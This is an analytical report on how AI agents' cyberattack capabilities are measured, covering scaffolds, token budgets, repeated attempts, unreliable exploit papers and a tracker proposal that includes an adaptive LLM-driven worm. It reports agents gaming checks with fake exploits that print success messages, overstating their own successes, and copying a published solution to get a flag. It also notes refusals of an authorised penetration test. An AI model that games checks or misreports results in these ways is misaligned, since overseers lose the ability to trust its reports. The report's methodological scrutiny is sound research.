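Two teams can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions because one tried harder. Attack papers may show a capability first partly because researchers can spend months on one scaffold, while benchmarks run many models through a simple one. If so, the papers show what existing models can do with help, and benchmarks show the same abilities later, when testers try harder or newer models no longer need the help. Incalmo is the clearest example among the six cases because its toolkit let Sonnet 4 succeed on 37 networks instead of 3.

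A score depends on the model and on at least five other things:

*Score = f(model, scaffold, tools, hints, compute budget, number of attempts)*

Changing the hints or the compute an agent gets can change the verdict on what it can do. The Illinois group's GPT-4 agent exploited 87 percent of the flaws it was tested on with hints, and 7 percent without them. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint tests with Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens but might reach 30 percent with 50 million. If a laboratory required extra safeguards for any model above 20 percent, this model would need them only if it was tested with the larger token budget.

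### The same model in three scaffolds

The most realistic comparison of scaffolds is in *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025). The researchers paid ten security professionals to spend up to ten hours each looking for flaws in the computer science networks of a large research university, which have about 8,000 machines. They gave several AI agents the same job and scored each finding for technical difficulty and severity.

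One of the agents was ARTEMIS, the team's own scaffold. Its supervisor model keeps notes and a task list, and starts sub-agents with instructions tailored to their jobs. Another module checks that findings are relevant and reproducible. ARTEMIS can run for many hours because it works in sessions, summarising its progress and clearing the model's context between them.

| Scaffold | Model | Total score | Professionals it outscored (of 10) |
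|---|---|---|---|
| ARTEMIS | A mixture of models | 95.2 | 9 |
| ARTEMIS | GPT-5 | 53.2 | 5 |
| Codex | GPT-5 | 38.6 | 2 |
| CyAgent | Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.6 | 0 |
| CyAgent | GPT-5 | 19.4 | 0 |

CyAgent is the scaffold that the Cybench team wrote for its puzzles. A study that used only CyAgent would have found GPT-5 worse than every professional, but with ARTEMIS the same model did about as well as a typical professional. Part of the difference was that ARTEMIS ran for longer. It ran for 16 hours, of which its team counted the first ten, while CyAgent stopped in just under two hours and Codex in under 20 minutes.

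GPT-5 solved 48.6 percent of the Cybench puzzles with the ARTEMIS scaffold and 45.9 percent with CyAgent, a gap that Lin and colleagues attribute to chance. A puzzle benchmark would therefore not have shown ARTEMIS's advantage, which appeared only in long, unstructured work.

Specialised scaffolds do not always work outside the setting they were built for. Incalmo got stuck while exploring the university's network and found nothing. Claude Code and a security scaffold called MAPTA refused the task, so they also found nothing. ARTEMIS had no refusals, although it used the same underlying models.

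The team also tested whether hints would help ARTEMIS find four flaws that professionals had found and it had missed. ARTEMIS found each flaw in at least one trial, mostly when the hints were detailed. Lin and colleagues conclude that its main weakness was recognising flaws rather than exploiting them. The evidence for this is thin because the agent had only one trial at each level of detail.

The overall ranking is also rough, because the samples were too small for statistical tests and the university's IT staff, who knew about the study, allowed actions they would normally have blocked. The abstract compares $18 an hour for some versions of ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the version that came second overall cost $59 an hour.

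### When an ordinary coding agent does as well

Months of work on a scaffold do not always lead to a better result. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe a March 2025 hacking competition that they opened to outside teams' agents. They chose 20 puzzles and expected AI to solve about half, based on earlier tests of their own agent. That agent solved 14, and four others solved 19 each. One of the four came from a team that spent about 500 hours on its scaffold, and another came from a person who spent 17 hours adapting existing tools. A third was ordinary Claude Code with a prompt about hacking puzzles.

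A tester who relied on the organisers' first agent would have underestimated the models, but closing the gap took little work. The gap was wider in a harder competition a week later, where the 500-hour scaffold solved 20 of 62 puzzles and Claude Code solved 5. Missing tools explain much of that difference, because about two-thirds of the puzzles required contact with other machines and Petrov and Volkov had not designed their Claude Code set-up for that.

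In *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs: A Second Look*, Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues (2026) compared Claude Code with three designs of their own on 30 web-hacking puzzles. The simplest design was a single agent. The second added an evaluator that could reject the agent's next command, and the third also added a planner. Each design solved 19 puzzles with GPT-5, and so did Claude Code.

The tie does not show that the scaffolds were equally good, because Claude Code had one attempt per puzzle and the other designs had three. With one attempt, those designs solved between 15 and 18 puzzles on average, slightly fewer than Claude Code. But Claude Code also used a different model, Opus 4.5, which may explain its lead.

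Comparisons within the study are easier to interpret. Switching from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5 raised the number of puzzles the single agent solved from 9 to 19. Adding the evaluator and planner did not raise the total, but it increased the number of puzzles solved in all three attempts from 12 to 16 and cut the average cost from $0.90 to $0.59. Some failures occurred because the three puzzles on cross-site scripting (getting a website to run an attacker's code in a visitor's browser) required a browser, which none of the systems had.

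The 30 puzzles came from a set of 104 released by the security company XBOW. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, Dhakal, Neupane and Chaudhary (2026) ran three ordinary coding agents on the full set with GPT-5. Codex did best, solving 70 puzzles (67 percent) in each of two passes, and adding security advice to its prompt did not help. Earlier that year, the PentestGPT group had reported 40 to 49 percent for five specialised systems using GPT-5 on the same set, though the two teams' set-ups differed. Dhakal and colleagues still conclude that specialised systems can add measurable gains over ordinary agents that use the same model.

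In ExploitBench, the choice of scaffold mattered much less than the choice of model. Lee and Brumley ran GPT-5.5 in their own uniform scaffold and in OpenAI's Codex. With Codex, GPT-5.5 exploited one flaw to run its own code, compared with none when it used the uniform scaffold, and each run cost about a fifth as much. In the uniform scaffold, Mythos Preview did this with 18 flaws.

Lee and Brumley also tried coaching the models with automatic reminders to submit work, to consolidate near the end of the budget and to continue after stopping early. This coaching raised the number of flaws through which GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the engine's sandbox from 13 to 22. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the number fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early. Using the same scaffold for every model can still favour some models over others.

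Tests on software tasks suggest the same. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), neither Claude Code nor Codex clearly beat METR's own scaffolds, one of which is a simple loop. However, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues found tentative evidence that scaffolds designed for particular benchmarks can outperform a general one.

These results conflict less than they seem to. Ordinary coding agents can do most of what a self-contained puzzle requires, such as writing a script, running it and correcting it. A specialised scaffold helps more when the agent has to work for hours, keep track of many machines or use tools that a coding agent lacks. Elicitation is therefore more likely to explain why papers are ahead of benchmarks on attacks against whole networks than on attacks against single websites or programs.

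### What a larger token budget reveals

AISI acknowledges that its time-horizon tests understate what models can do, because they limit models to 2.5 million tokens per task and use a simple scaffold. Its cyber ranges allow up to 100 million tokens, and it thinks performance would probably keep improving with more.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increases the best models' time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14, at an 80 percent success rate. A sevenfold increase is about 2.8 doublings, which would take 13 months at AISI's earlier estimate of 4.7 months per doubling. A difference in token budgets alone could therefore produce a lead about as long as those measured for the Illinois and Incalmo papers.

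The token limit also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60 percent steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million. That difference would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

A low token limit affects long tasks most, because the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time a person would take. No model completed The Last Ones, the 32-step company network, with a budget below 30 million tokens. A tester who stopped every run at 10 million would have reported that no model could complete the task.

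Larger token budgets help more on some tests than on others. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, all ten models tested on hacking puzzles were still improving at 50 million tokens. On SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, nearly doubling the budget to 30 million tokens raised the score by only 0.3 percentage points. In the hacking tests, the software told the models whether they had solved a puzzle, so they could keep searching if they had not. Agents that cannot check their own work may gain less from extra tokens.

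A budget can also be too large to be economical. Irregular proposed choosing a budget by its cost per success, which the Illinois group had also estimated. In Irregular's tests with AISI, this cost was high for small budgets, which produced few successes, then fell, and rose again as agents spent more tokens on hopeless approaches. The budget with the lowest cost per success indicates what an attacker with limited money would do, while larger budgets show what a well-funded attacker could do.

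### What repeated attempts add

Trying again is the simplest form of elicitation. Researchers use *pass@k* for the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, then:

*pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k*

An agent with a 10 percent chance of success per attempt has a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts (1 − 0.9^10). One paper could accurately report a 10 percent success rate for this agent and another a 65 percent rate, if the second counts success in any of ten attempts. The agent would need 29 attempts to reach 95 percent.

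The calculation works for a single task, but it can mislead when applied to an average over many tasks. If an agent has an average success rate of 10 percent because it always solves one task in ten and never solves the others, ten attempts at each task still give 10 percent. The table below compares some actual results with what the formula would predict if all the tasks in a test were equally hard.

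| Test | Average success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted by the formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois group, test websites | 43% | 5 | 94% | 73% |
| Illinois group, flaws with descriptions | 40% | 5 | 92% | 87% |
| Illinois group, agent teams | 18% | 5 | 63% | 42% |
| Dhakal and colleagues, Codex with GPT-5 | 67% | 2 | 89% | 78% |
| Bouchari and colleagues, planner design with GPT-5 | 59% | 3 | 93% | 63% |

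Repeated attempts helped less than predicted in every test, and the shortfall varied widely. A reader therefore cannot calculate one rate from the other, so a paper needs to report both.

Which rate matters more depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. An attacker who searches a copy of a program for flaws can fail without being noticed and needs only one success. On a company's network, failed attempts may alert defenders, so the success rate per attempt is a better guide.

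### When researchers get too little out of a model

Academic researchers can also underestimate models, partly because of cost. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60. Dhakal and colleagues capped spending at $0.75 per puzzle. Bouchari and colleagues gave Claude Code only one attempt per puzzle because they reached their usage limit after about three puzzles a day. Harder tests cost far more. In the main version of ExploitBench, Mythos Preview's runs averaged $204 each, or about $25,000 for three attempts at each of the 41 flaws.

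Older models are another reason, since a scaffold built around one model takes time to rebuild and retest for the next.

Safeguards can keep researchers from testing a model at all. Singer and colleagues left OpenAI's GPT-5 and "o" series of reasoning models out of the Incalmo study because the public service blocked those models from carrying out attacks, and tested GPT-4o instead. The ExploitGym team needed OpenAI's help to avoid a similar problem. Refusals are weak evidence about a model's underlying ability. Those in the ARTEMIS study are weak evidence even about what the public could do with the models, since the same models did the work with a different scaffold.

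The original argument therefore holds only for some pairs of papers and benchmarks. A university team with a specialised scaffold probably gets more out of a model than a benchmark run with a plain scaffold and a small budget. But the team may well get less than a developer or government institute that can use 100 million tokens per attempt with the safeguards off.

### Is the advantage shrinking?

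Hand-built scaffolds seem to be helping less, at least on shorter tasks. Newer Claude models used ordinary tools to complete some attacks that once required Incalmo. Dhakal and colleagues found that Codex, with no security-specific additions, performed substantially better when GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5. The change narrowed the gap with specialised systems and sometimes closed it.

Benchmarks now also use better scaffolds. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tests GPT-5.5 in Codex and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, and gives agents up to 500 rounds for tasks that follow a break-in. An attack paper that uses the same products no longer gets much advantage from its scaffold.

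However, some scaffolds still help better models. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran four agent scaffolds with three Claude models on 17 new puzzles from a live university competition. All the scaffolds did similarly badly with the weaker models, but their design made a large difference with stronger ones. The best combination of model and scaffold cost $96 and would have come second among the human teams. A model may need a certain level of ability before it can benefit from long-term planning and better tools.

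Newer models also gain more from extra tokens than older ones did, so the advantage may be moving from teams with a clever design to teams that can afford long runs and many attempts. The evidence for this is stronger for hacking puzzles than for attacks on live networks. ARTEMIS is one of very few comparisons on live networks, and it used models from 2025.

If this continues, attack papers will lead benchmarks by less in areas that benchmarks already test well, because a good scaffold will add less to what an ordinary agent can do. They will still lead by more mainly on attacks that no benchmark covers, or on work too long and varied for a standard agent. Specialised scaffolds can still show early what later models will do unaided, but Incalmo's elicitation lead of 8 to 12 months is only one case, which is not enough to tell how long such leads usually are. When a result mainly requires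 money for computation, developers and government institutes are more likely than universities to show a capability first, and they can publish without waiting for a conference.

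## Attack papers that mislead

A paper that shows a capability before benchmarks do is useful only if the result is real or readers can tell when it isn't. Otherwise, they have to wait for a benchmark to confirm it. Some published exploits do not work, and some agents get the right answer without carrying out the attack. A real success can also mislead if it was the best of many attempts and the paper does not mention the others.

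### Nine pitfalls in 72 papers

*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 72 papers that used language models for security tasks or examined the models' own security. The papers appeared in 2023 and 2024 at the four main security conferences and four leading software-engineering ones. Two reviewers checked each paper for nine common pitfalls, first separately and then together. Every paper had at least one, and the papers discussed only 15.7 percent of the pitfalls that the reviewers judged present or likely.

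The reviewers found data leakage, in which a model has seen test material during training, in 47 papers, though they judged it only likely in 27 of them. Fifty-three papers described the model too vaguely for anyone to identify the exact version, and none of them mentioned the problem. In 34 papers, the researchers extended their findings to models they had not tested.

To test how much the model version matters, Evertz and colleagues repeated a published method for detecting hateful posts. The original paper had described the method as using GPT-4. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 caught 82 percent of the hateful posts, a January 2024 version caught 41 percent, and GPT-4.1, from April 2025, caught 62 percent. The later versions seemed to apply a stricter definition of hate. A missing version number is a particular problem for forecasters because they also can't tell how old the model was.

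The team also trained a small model to detect software flaws. Adding a fifth of the test data to the training data raised its F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. But when the team asked seven widely used models to complete 100 code-change descriptions from a public collection of flaws, none reproduced any of them. So test data does not necessarily inflate a result, even if it has been public for years.

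The audit does not directly estimate how often attack papers are wrong. It sorted the papers into six topics, such as flaw detection, flaw repair and model safety, but attacks by agents was not one of them. A pitfall also gives reason to doubt a result, but the result may still be correct.

### Exploits that pass the check but do not work

Researchers have found direct evidence of false successes by re-examining exploits that agents wrote. In *I Can't Believe It's Not a Valid Exploit*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex write exploits for 20 known flaws in Java programs. To pass the automatic check, an exploit had to run without an error and print a success message. In most runs, it also had to reach a point in the code that a model had already flagged as suspicious.

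Of 338 runs, 116 passed. The team then recorded which code each exploit executed and compared it with the known location of the flaw. Only 65 of the 116 had reached the flaw, so 44 percent of the apparent successes were false. In the runs with the simpler check, the success rate fell from 87 to 37 percent.

Some of the false exploits contained their own imitation of the flawed code and attacked that instead of the real code. Others produced the expected result directly, or printed the success message whether or not the attack worked. Even the 65 may include failures, because an exploit can reach flawed code without taking advantage of it. In an earlier version of the paper, the team inspected the exploits by hand and judged 71.5 percent of them invalid.

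Agents' own reports of success are also unreliable. In *From Assistant to Agent*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested PentestGPT and two other systems on 20 published flaws, using GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1. The systems reported success in 132 of 360 runs, but the researchers could confirm only 69 of those successes after reading the full records. In the other 63, the systems had guessed the result, used an invalid route or misjudged the evidence. Claude's exaggerated claims had caused the same problem for the attackers in the GTG-1002 campaign.

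CyberGym guards against false successes by also running each input on the patched program, and Zhang and colleagues built a similar check into BountyBench. In *From Runnable to Verifiable*, Chen (2026) applied such a check to a published collection of 102 reproduced flaws. Of the 30 apparent successes for which Chen reached a verdict, 20 still produced the success signal on the patched software. One script crashed the encryption library OpenSSL in a way that affects every version. All 30 cases come from one paper's collection, so they don't provide an estimate for the field. Automatic checks can also miss real signals, as they did three times in a sample of 20 cases.

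Outsiders often cannot run such tests. Chen found 104 papers from 2023 to August 2026 in which language models or agents reproduced or validated real flaws. Only 59 had code or data that anyone could download. Chen tried 18 of those, and 10 ran without changes.

### Flags obtained without an attack

Benchmarks have the same weakness. In a capture-the-flag task, the software checks only whether the agent submits the right hidden string. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) traced how six models obtained the strings in 1,435 attempts at 240 puzzles from four benchmarks, including Cybench and InterCode-CTF. Two AI judges labelled each step, and security researchers reviewed a sample and the unclear cases.

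| How the agent got the flag | Share of 1,056 recovered flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the answer by reasoning alone | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

In most of the unsupported cases, the agent could read the flag without breaking in. Only 17 involved memory or an outside source. In one of these, Claude Opus 4.8 could not connect to its target, so it found the organisers' published solution online and took the flag from there.

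When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that followed an attack, every model's score fell by 17 to 23 percent, and the models' ranking changed. The share of flags that did not follow an attack varied much more between benchmarks, from 8.6 percent on one to 31.0 percent on Cybench.

If a paper reports a false success, it appears to be ahead of the benchmarks even though it didn't demonstrate the capability. A false first success on a benchmark has the opposite effect, because it makes the benchmark's date too early and a paper's real lead look shorter than it was.

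### Results that change with the run and the target

Most studies of attacking agents run each test only a few times. *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (Erdem, 2026) cites a survey that found between 1 and 10 runs per model. Erdem ran four models 100 times each against the same deliberately vulnerable server with three services to exploit.

| Model | Runs that exploited all three services (of 100) |
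|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 85 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 25 |

At Qwen's success rate, a team that ran the test once would have a 75 percent chance of reporting a failure, but a team that ran it five times would have a 76 percent chance of seeing at least one full success.

Claude's figure is misleading for another reason. An overload of Anthropic's servers cut short all 39 runs in which Claude fell short of full success. An early draft of the paper counted these interruptions as safety refusals, which would have suggested that Claude's safeguards often stopped the attack. Erdem corrected the mistake after checking the complete logs.

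Running each task only a few times also makes it hard to compare methods. *Where Do the Tokens Go?* (2026), a study of the cost of flaw-finding agents, acknowledges that one run per task cannot separate a method's effect from chance.

Results vary at least as much from one target to another. In *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) gave agents descriptions of 80 real web flaws and the source code of the affected software. The agents had to set up the software, find the flaw and write a working exploit. The best combination, the general coding agent OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, reproduced 22.5 percent of the flaws within three attempts.

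That combination reproduced 63 percent of one type of flaw found in JavaScript libraries, which need little set-up. It reproduced only 8 percent of the flaws that let an attacker run code on a server and none of the SQL injection flaws, which give an attacker access to a database. The agents struggled to configure services that depended on databases and several other components. They also had no browser, so they often could not log in.

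The zero for SQL injection is probably due to this extra work, not to an inability to attack databases. In Erdem's test, where the server was already running, the models succeeded at SQL injection in 44 to 92 percent of runs. Attackers usually target systems that someone else has set up, so Liu and colleagues' results may underestimate what agents could do in an attack.

### How selection can look like progress

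An attack paper, by definition, reports an attack that worked. Reviewers have good reason to prefer new, successful attacks, since a failure may only mean that the team used a weak model or a poor scaffold. A team whose agent fails therefore has little to submit, and its attempt may never become public. Broad evaluations like the one by Liu and colleagues do include failures, but nobody can tell how many others went unpublished.

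Published papers often leave out failures as well. *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security* (Happe and Cito, 2025) reviewed how researchers test AI systems that carry out attacks. According to Milner and colleagues, the review found that most papers reported little beyond the number of successes, and that the tests differed too much to compare.

Authors also choose their targets, which can raise the success rate they report. A team that tested only the JavaScript library flaws in Liu and colleagues' collection could have reported a 63 percent success rate. Liu and colleagues also dropped every project larger than 30 megabytes, which cut 744 candidate flaws to 224 and skewed the collection toward small programs.

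The scoring rule can also change which model ranks higher. With one attempt per flaw, OpenHands reproduced 13.8 percent of the flaws using GPT-4.1 and 10.0 percent using Claude Sonnet 4. With three attempts per flaw, where one success was enough, it reproduced 20.0 percent using GPT-4.1 and 22.5 percent using Claude Sonnet 4.

If only the best results are published, a field can seem to advance even when its agents haven't improved. Suppose every team has the same agent, which has a 30 percent chance of exploiting any given flaw, and tests it on ten flaws. If more teams try each year but only the one with the highest score publishes, published scores will tend to rise.

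| Year | Teams | True success rate | Average published success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 30% | 38% |
| Second | 5 | 30% | 47% |
| Third | 20 | 30% | 58% |

A reader would see success rates rise by about ten percentage points a year, even though the agent never improved. If the winning team in the third year tried ten new flaws, it would average 30 percent again. The same thing happens when one team tries 20 prompts and reports only the best one.

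This kind of selection cannot explain the largest jumps, such as the one between Mythos Preview and its predecessor in Anthropic's Firefox test. It matters more when a paper reports a modest gain on 10 or 20 hand-picked targets.

### When one success is enough

A forecaster needs only one valid success, not a representative success rate, to know that agents can do something at all. Big Sleep's discovery of a flaw in SQLite counts because the developers confirmed the flaw by fixing it. Critics cast doubt on the Illinois group's 87 percent success rate, but CVE-Bench later confirmed that agents could exploit some published flaws.

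This argument holds when the success is real, the agent did the work itself, and failed attempts would not stop an attacker, as in a search for flaws in a copy of a program.

Whether a success is genuine depends on what the test is meant to measure. *Ulysses* (2026) describes a system that judges web exploits by their effects, so its basic check cannot show which flaw an exploit used. When the agent knows nothing about the flaws in advance, the researchers accept any real exploit as a valid discovery. The same result might be a false success in a test of whether the agent can exploit a particular flaw. Similarly, *Antiproof* (2026) treats a crash in an isolated test as proof that a flaw exists, but not that an attacker could use it against a working system.

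The argument fails when successes are rare and the check is unreliable. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts, one truly succeeds, and the check wrongly accepts 1 percent of the failures. About 11 attempts will then pass the check, but 10 of them will be failures. A paper that presents one of the 11 without further checking has about a 9 percent chance of presenting the real success. A long search for a single success therefore needs a stricter check than a test in which the agent usually succeeds.

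One success is also not enough to estimate how much an attack costs, how likely it is to work on a network where failures alert the defenders, or how fast agents are improving. These estimates require the number of attempts as well as successes.

Even many failures cannot show that something is impossible. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on its own benchmark of ten practice machines of low to moderate difficulty. No agent gained full control of any machine in preliminary tests, and the best model completed an average of 35 percent of the intermediate steps. The paper concluded that current agents "remain limited", but the team had excluded the most expensive models to save money. The paper appeared at a conference in July 2026, three months after AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps of The Last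 Ones.

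## How forecasters and laboratories could track the literature

Researchers already collect papers on AI and cyberattacks, but mostly for surveys that only cover papers up to a fixed date. Forecasters need a record more like an economic data series, which someone updates by fixed rules and later checks against events.

### Present practice

For their review, Guo and colleagues searched Google Scholar for work published between 2021 and August 2025. They included preprints, company reports, blog posts and social media, and found more than 500 items. Five researchers cut these to 183 and used those to judge how far AI had affected each stage of an attack.

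A review that gives priority to conference publications, preprints from leading laboratories and companies, and highly cited work keeps out weak papers. But it can miss early signs of new capabilities, because a new preprint from a little-known team has neither citations nor a conference. One-off reviews also go out of date quickly. Guo and colleagues concluded that AI could write simple exploits but not chains of them. That conclusion needed rechecking eight months after their search ended, when Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had exploited every major browser and operating system.

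The team also surveyed experts, who expected AI to favour attackers by 31.7 percent within two years and by 0.46 percent within ten. Nobody can check these forecasts, because no observable event corresponds to an advantage of 31.7 percent.

Public lists of papers are easier to keep current. One list of research on automated penetration testing has 69 entries, which readers can filter by year, design and degree of automation. It is a useful starting point, but some entries predate language models, and its dates are inconsistent. It dates PentestGPT to 2024, the year of its proceedings, but dates the Illinois paper on agent teams to 2025, when neither its preprint nor its proceedings appeared.

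Published forecasts have made little visible use of attack papers. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of rapid AI progress, combined a curve fitted to Cybench scores with polls of about 30 and 10 workshop participants. It projected that the leading company's best internal model would score 80 percent in December 2025 and 100 percent in December 2026.

Dated figures like these are better than vague predictions, but outsiders cannot observe a company's internal models, and published scores are a poor substitute if they are out of date. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) lists 55 percent as the best Cybench result in February 2026, which would make Dean's first projection look far too high. But the same table lists 12.5 percent for CVE-Bench, in the month when OpenAI reported 90 percent on 34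 of that benchmark's 40 tasks. Forecasters therefore need to name in advance the source they will use to judge a forecast.

Definitions cause a similar problem. *Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, by Ee, Rosen and colleagues, forecasts when AI systems will run whole campaigns at the level of top criminal groups. Experts could disagree for years about whether a system had reached that level.

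AI laboratories' safety frameworks set capability thresholds at which a developer must add safeguards. Ee and colleagues report that leading developers have begun to reach their own thresholds for cybersecurity. Outside research seems to enter this process mainly through benchmarks and test networks, such as CyberGym, ExploitGym and the Incalmo team's networks, which developers run on their own models. There is little public evidence that any developer follows attack papers systematically.

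### Watching and screening

Anyone tracking the literature should watch preprints most closely, since they usually appear months before the proceedings. Lists of accepted papers are still worth checking because some teams, like Halligan's, don't seem to post preprints.

Accepted papers are a small, selective sample. According to a reviewer's blog post, *Reviewing at S&P 2026*, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted 253 of 1,995 submissions that year, or about one in eight. The reviewer says the committee rejected some papers that had found real vulnerabilities, so rejection is weak evidence that an attack did not work.

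Workshops accept smaller studies, including some that test other people's results. The 7 December programme in CSET's *18th Cyber Security Experimentation and Test Workshop* (2026) includes a paper that replays and audits an agent-security benchmark. But workshop papers can be old too. In November 2026, AISec's *19th ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security* (2026) gave an award to a paper on defending against AI attackers that the penetration-testing list dates to 2024.

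Practitioner talks can reveal changes in cost or speed that a list of new capabilities would miss. Campus Technology's *Research Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research, released around that summer's Black Hat conference, suggesting that AI was making attacks faster and more numerous without replacing the usual methods. A tracker should therefore record time and cost even when the attack is familiar.

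Software can do the first round of screening. A page at Waseda University continues a list of 13,697 papers that the security researcher Nicholas Carlini compiled. A simple program was trained on the original list to recognize words that mark a relevant paper. It scores new preprints and displays those it rates at least 40 percent likely to belong on the list. It selected 2,806 papers between mid-September 2025 and the start of September 2026, roughly 240 a month.

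When tested on papers held back from training, the program ranked a relevant paper above an irrelevant one 99.8 percent of the time. That figure does not measure how many relevant papers fall below the 40 percent cut-off. The list also includes many attacks on AI, so anyone tracking attacks by AI would have to train a new version on their own examples.

Searching titles for keywords can miss many relevant papers. When Gringras and Salahshoor checked their search against two topic categories in the OpenAlex database, they estimated that it had found about 60 percent of the relevant papers. A tracker can find some of the missing papers by checking each new paper's references and the later work that cites it.

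### Coding each paper

Next, two people should independently fill in the same form for every paper that passes the screen, then resolve any disagreements. AI can draft the entries, but people need to check them. In a sample of 150 papers, Gringras and Salahshoor found that three AI models agreed exactly in only 79 percent of cases on which model was the main one tested.

Gringras and Salahshoor have proposed a reporting checklist, VERSIO-AI, that would make this work easier. It has 13 items, and they consider three essential for most papers:

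- the exact version of the model
- the level of AI capability that the paper's claims cover, which should match the model tested
- whether the model's reasoning mode was on, if it has one

They estimate that authors could report all three in about two sentences, but few do. Of the papers on reasoning models whose full text they could examine, only 21.2 percent disclosed whether reasoning was on. This setting can matter a great deal, as it did for GPT-5 on CyberGym.

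For each attack paper, the tracker should also record the target, the amount of human help, the number of attempts and how the team confirmed its successes. The confirmation method matters because automatic checks often accept attacks that did not work. If the paper leaves something out, that field should stay blank, because a guess would hide the gap from later readers.

### A live example: the adaptive worm

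A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another. Conventional worms carry a fixed set of exploits, so defenders can stop them by patching the flaws those exploits use. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2 June 2026) describes a worm that uses a language model to work out a separate attack on each machine it targets.

| Field | Entry for the worm preprint |
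|---|---|
| Dates | Preprint on 2 June 2026; in peer review at the time |
| Task | Break into machines, gain control and spread from them to others |
| Target | An isolated network of 33 machines with Linux, Windows and internet-connected devices, in which the team had planted common flaws |
| Autonomy | No human help during a run |
| Model and release date | Blank: an open-weight model that runs on one graphics processor, but the team does not name it |
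| Scaffold | Built for the purpose; the team withholds important details |
| Budget | Seven days per run |
| Attempts | 15 runs |
| Success | Control of 23.1 machines and copies on 20.4, on average |
| Code and data | Restricted; the team is arranging access for vetted researchers and plans to release the test network |

The form exposes an error in the preprint's summary. Guan and colleagues write that the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network on average, but it exploited an average of 23.1 of the 33 machines, which is 70 percent. Dividing 23.1 by 31.3, the average number of flaws the worm identified, gives 73.8 percent. The figure for spreading, 61.8 percent, is correct.

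Neither percentage predicts how far such a worm would spread in an ordinary company, because the team chose and planted the flaws, and a real network might have fewer. To limit misuse, the team gave the worm no tools for hiding its activity, so a criminal version might be harder to detect.

The missing model name is a bigger problem for forecasting. Gizmodo also describes the model only as open-source, without naming it. The worm used public advisories to exploit three flaws from 2026 that were disclosed after the model's training data ended, but forecasters cannot infer the model's release date or its scores on other tests from that. The team could reduce this problem by giving the name to vetted researchers or promising to publish it on a set date.

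If the result holds up, it is another case of a scaffold revealing a capability that weaker tests missed. Guan and colleagues cite earlier evaluations that rated models of this size too weak to pose a serious threat of this kind, and they attribute their different result largely to the software around the model.

Anthropic provided some support four months later. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Small AI Models Could Soon Self-Replicate on IoT Devices, Anthropic Warns* that cheap television boxes ran capable models in experiments. Anthropic concluded that small models might soon be able to spread across such devices by themselves. The experiments make the threat more plausible but do not reproduce the worm. Outside opinion was divided in June, when Page (2026) reported in *'You can't patch your way out of it'* that some experts saw no reason to panic.

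The best confirmation would be a second team getting a similar result on a network the first team had not designed. Tests with active defenders would show whether the worm threatens organisations with good security. The warning would be much weaker if vetted researchers ran the original software and it rarely spread, or if the records showed that it relied on hints about the planted flaws. Criminal use would confirm the danger, but its absence for a year or two would prove little, because criminals may have cheaper methods.

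### Rerunning selected attacks

A tracker does not have the resources to repeat every experiment. The best candidates are attacks that testers can contain and that would change a forecast or a safeguard if they succeeded with a current model. Each rerun should test a new model and, if it is still available, the original one. If testers run only the new model and it fails, the cause could be a mistake in rebuilding the experiment.

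Small differences in set-up can add up to a large loss in a model's performance. Gringras and Salahshoor give the example of nine settings, such as tools and reasoning, that each retain 95 percent of full performance. If the losses multiply, 63 percent remains (0.95^9). Real settings interact, so the figure is only illustrative, but the example is a reason to reproduce the original conditions closely before calling a result false.

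The number of attempts limits what a failure can show. If an agent fails *n* times out of *n*, the highest success rate still compatible with the result at 95 percent confidence is:

*Upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)*

If an agent fails all 10 attempts at a task, its true success rate could still be as high as 26 percent. If it fails all 30, the rate could be as high as 9.5 percent. Thirty attempts would cost $300 at the $10 average for AISI's puzzle runs, and about $6,100 at the $204 average for Mythos Preview on ExploitBench.

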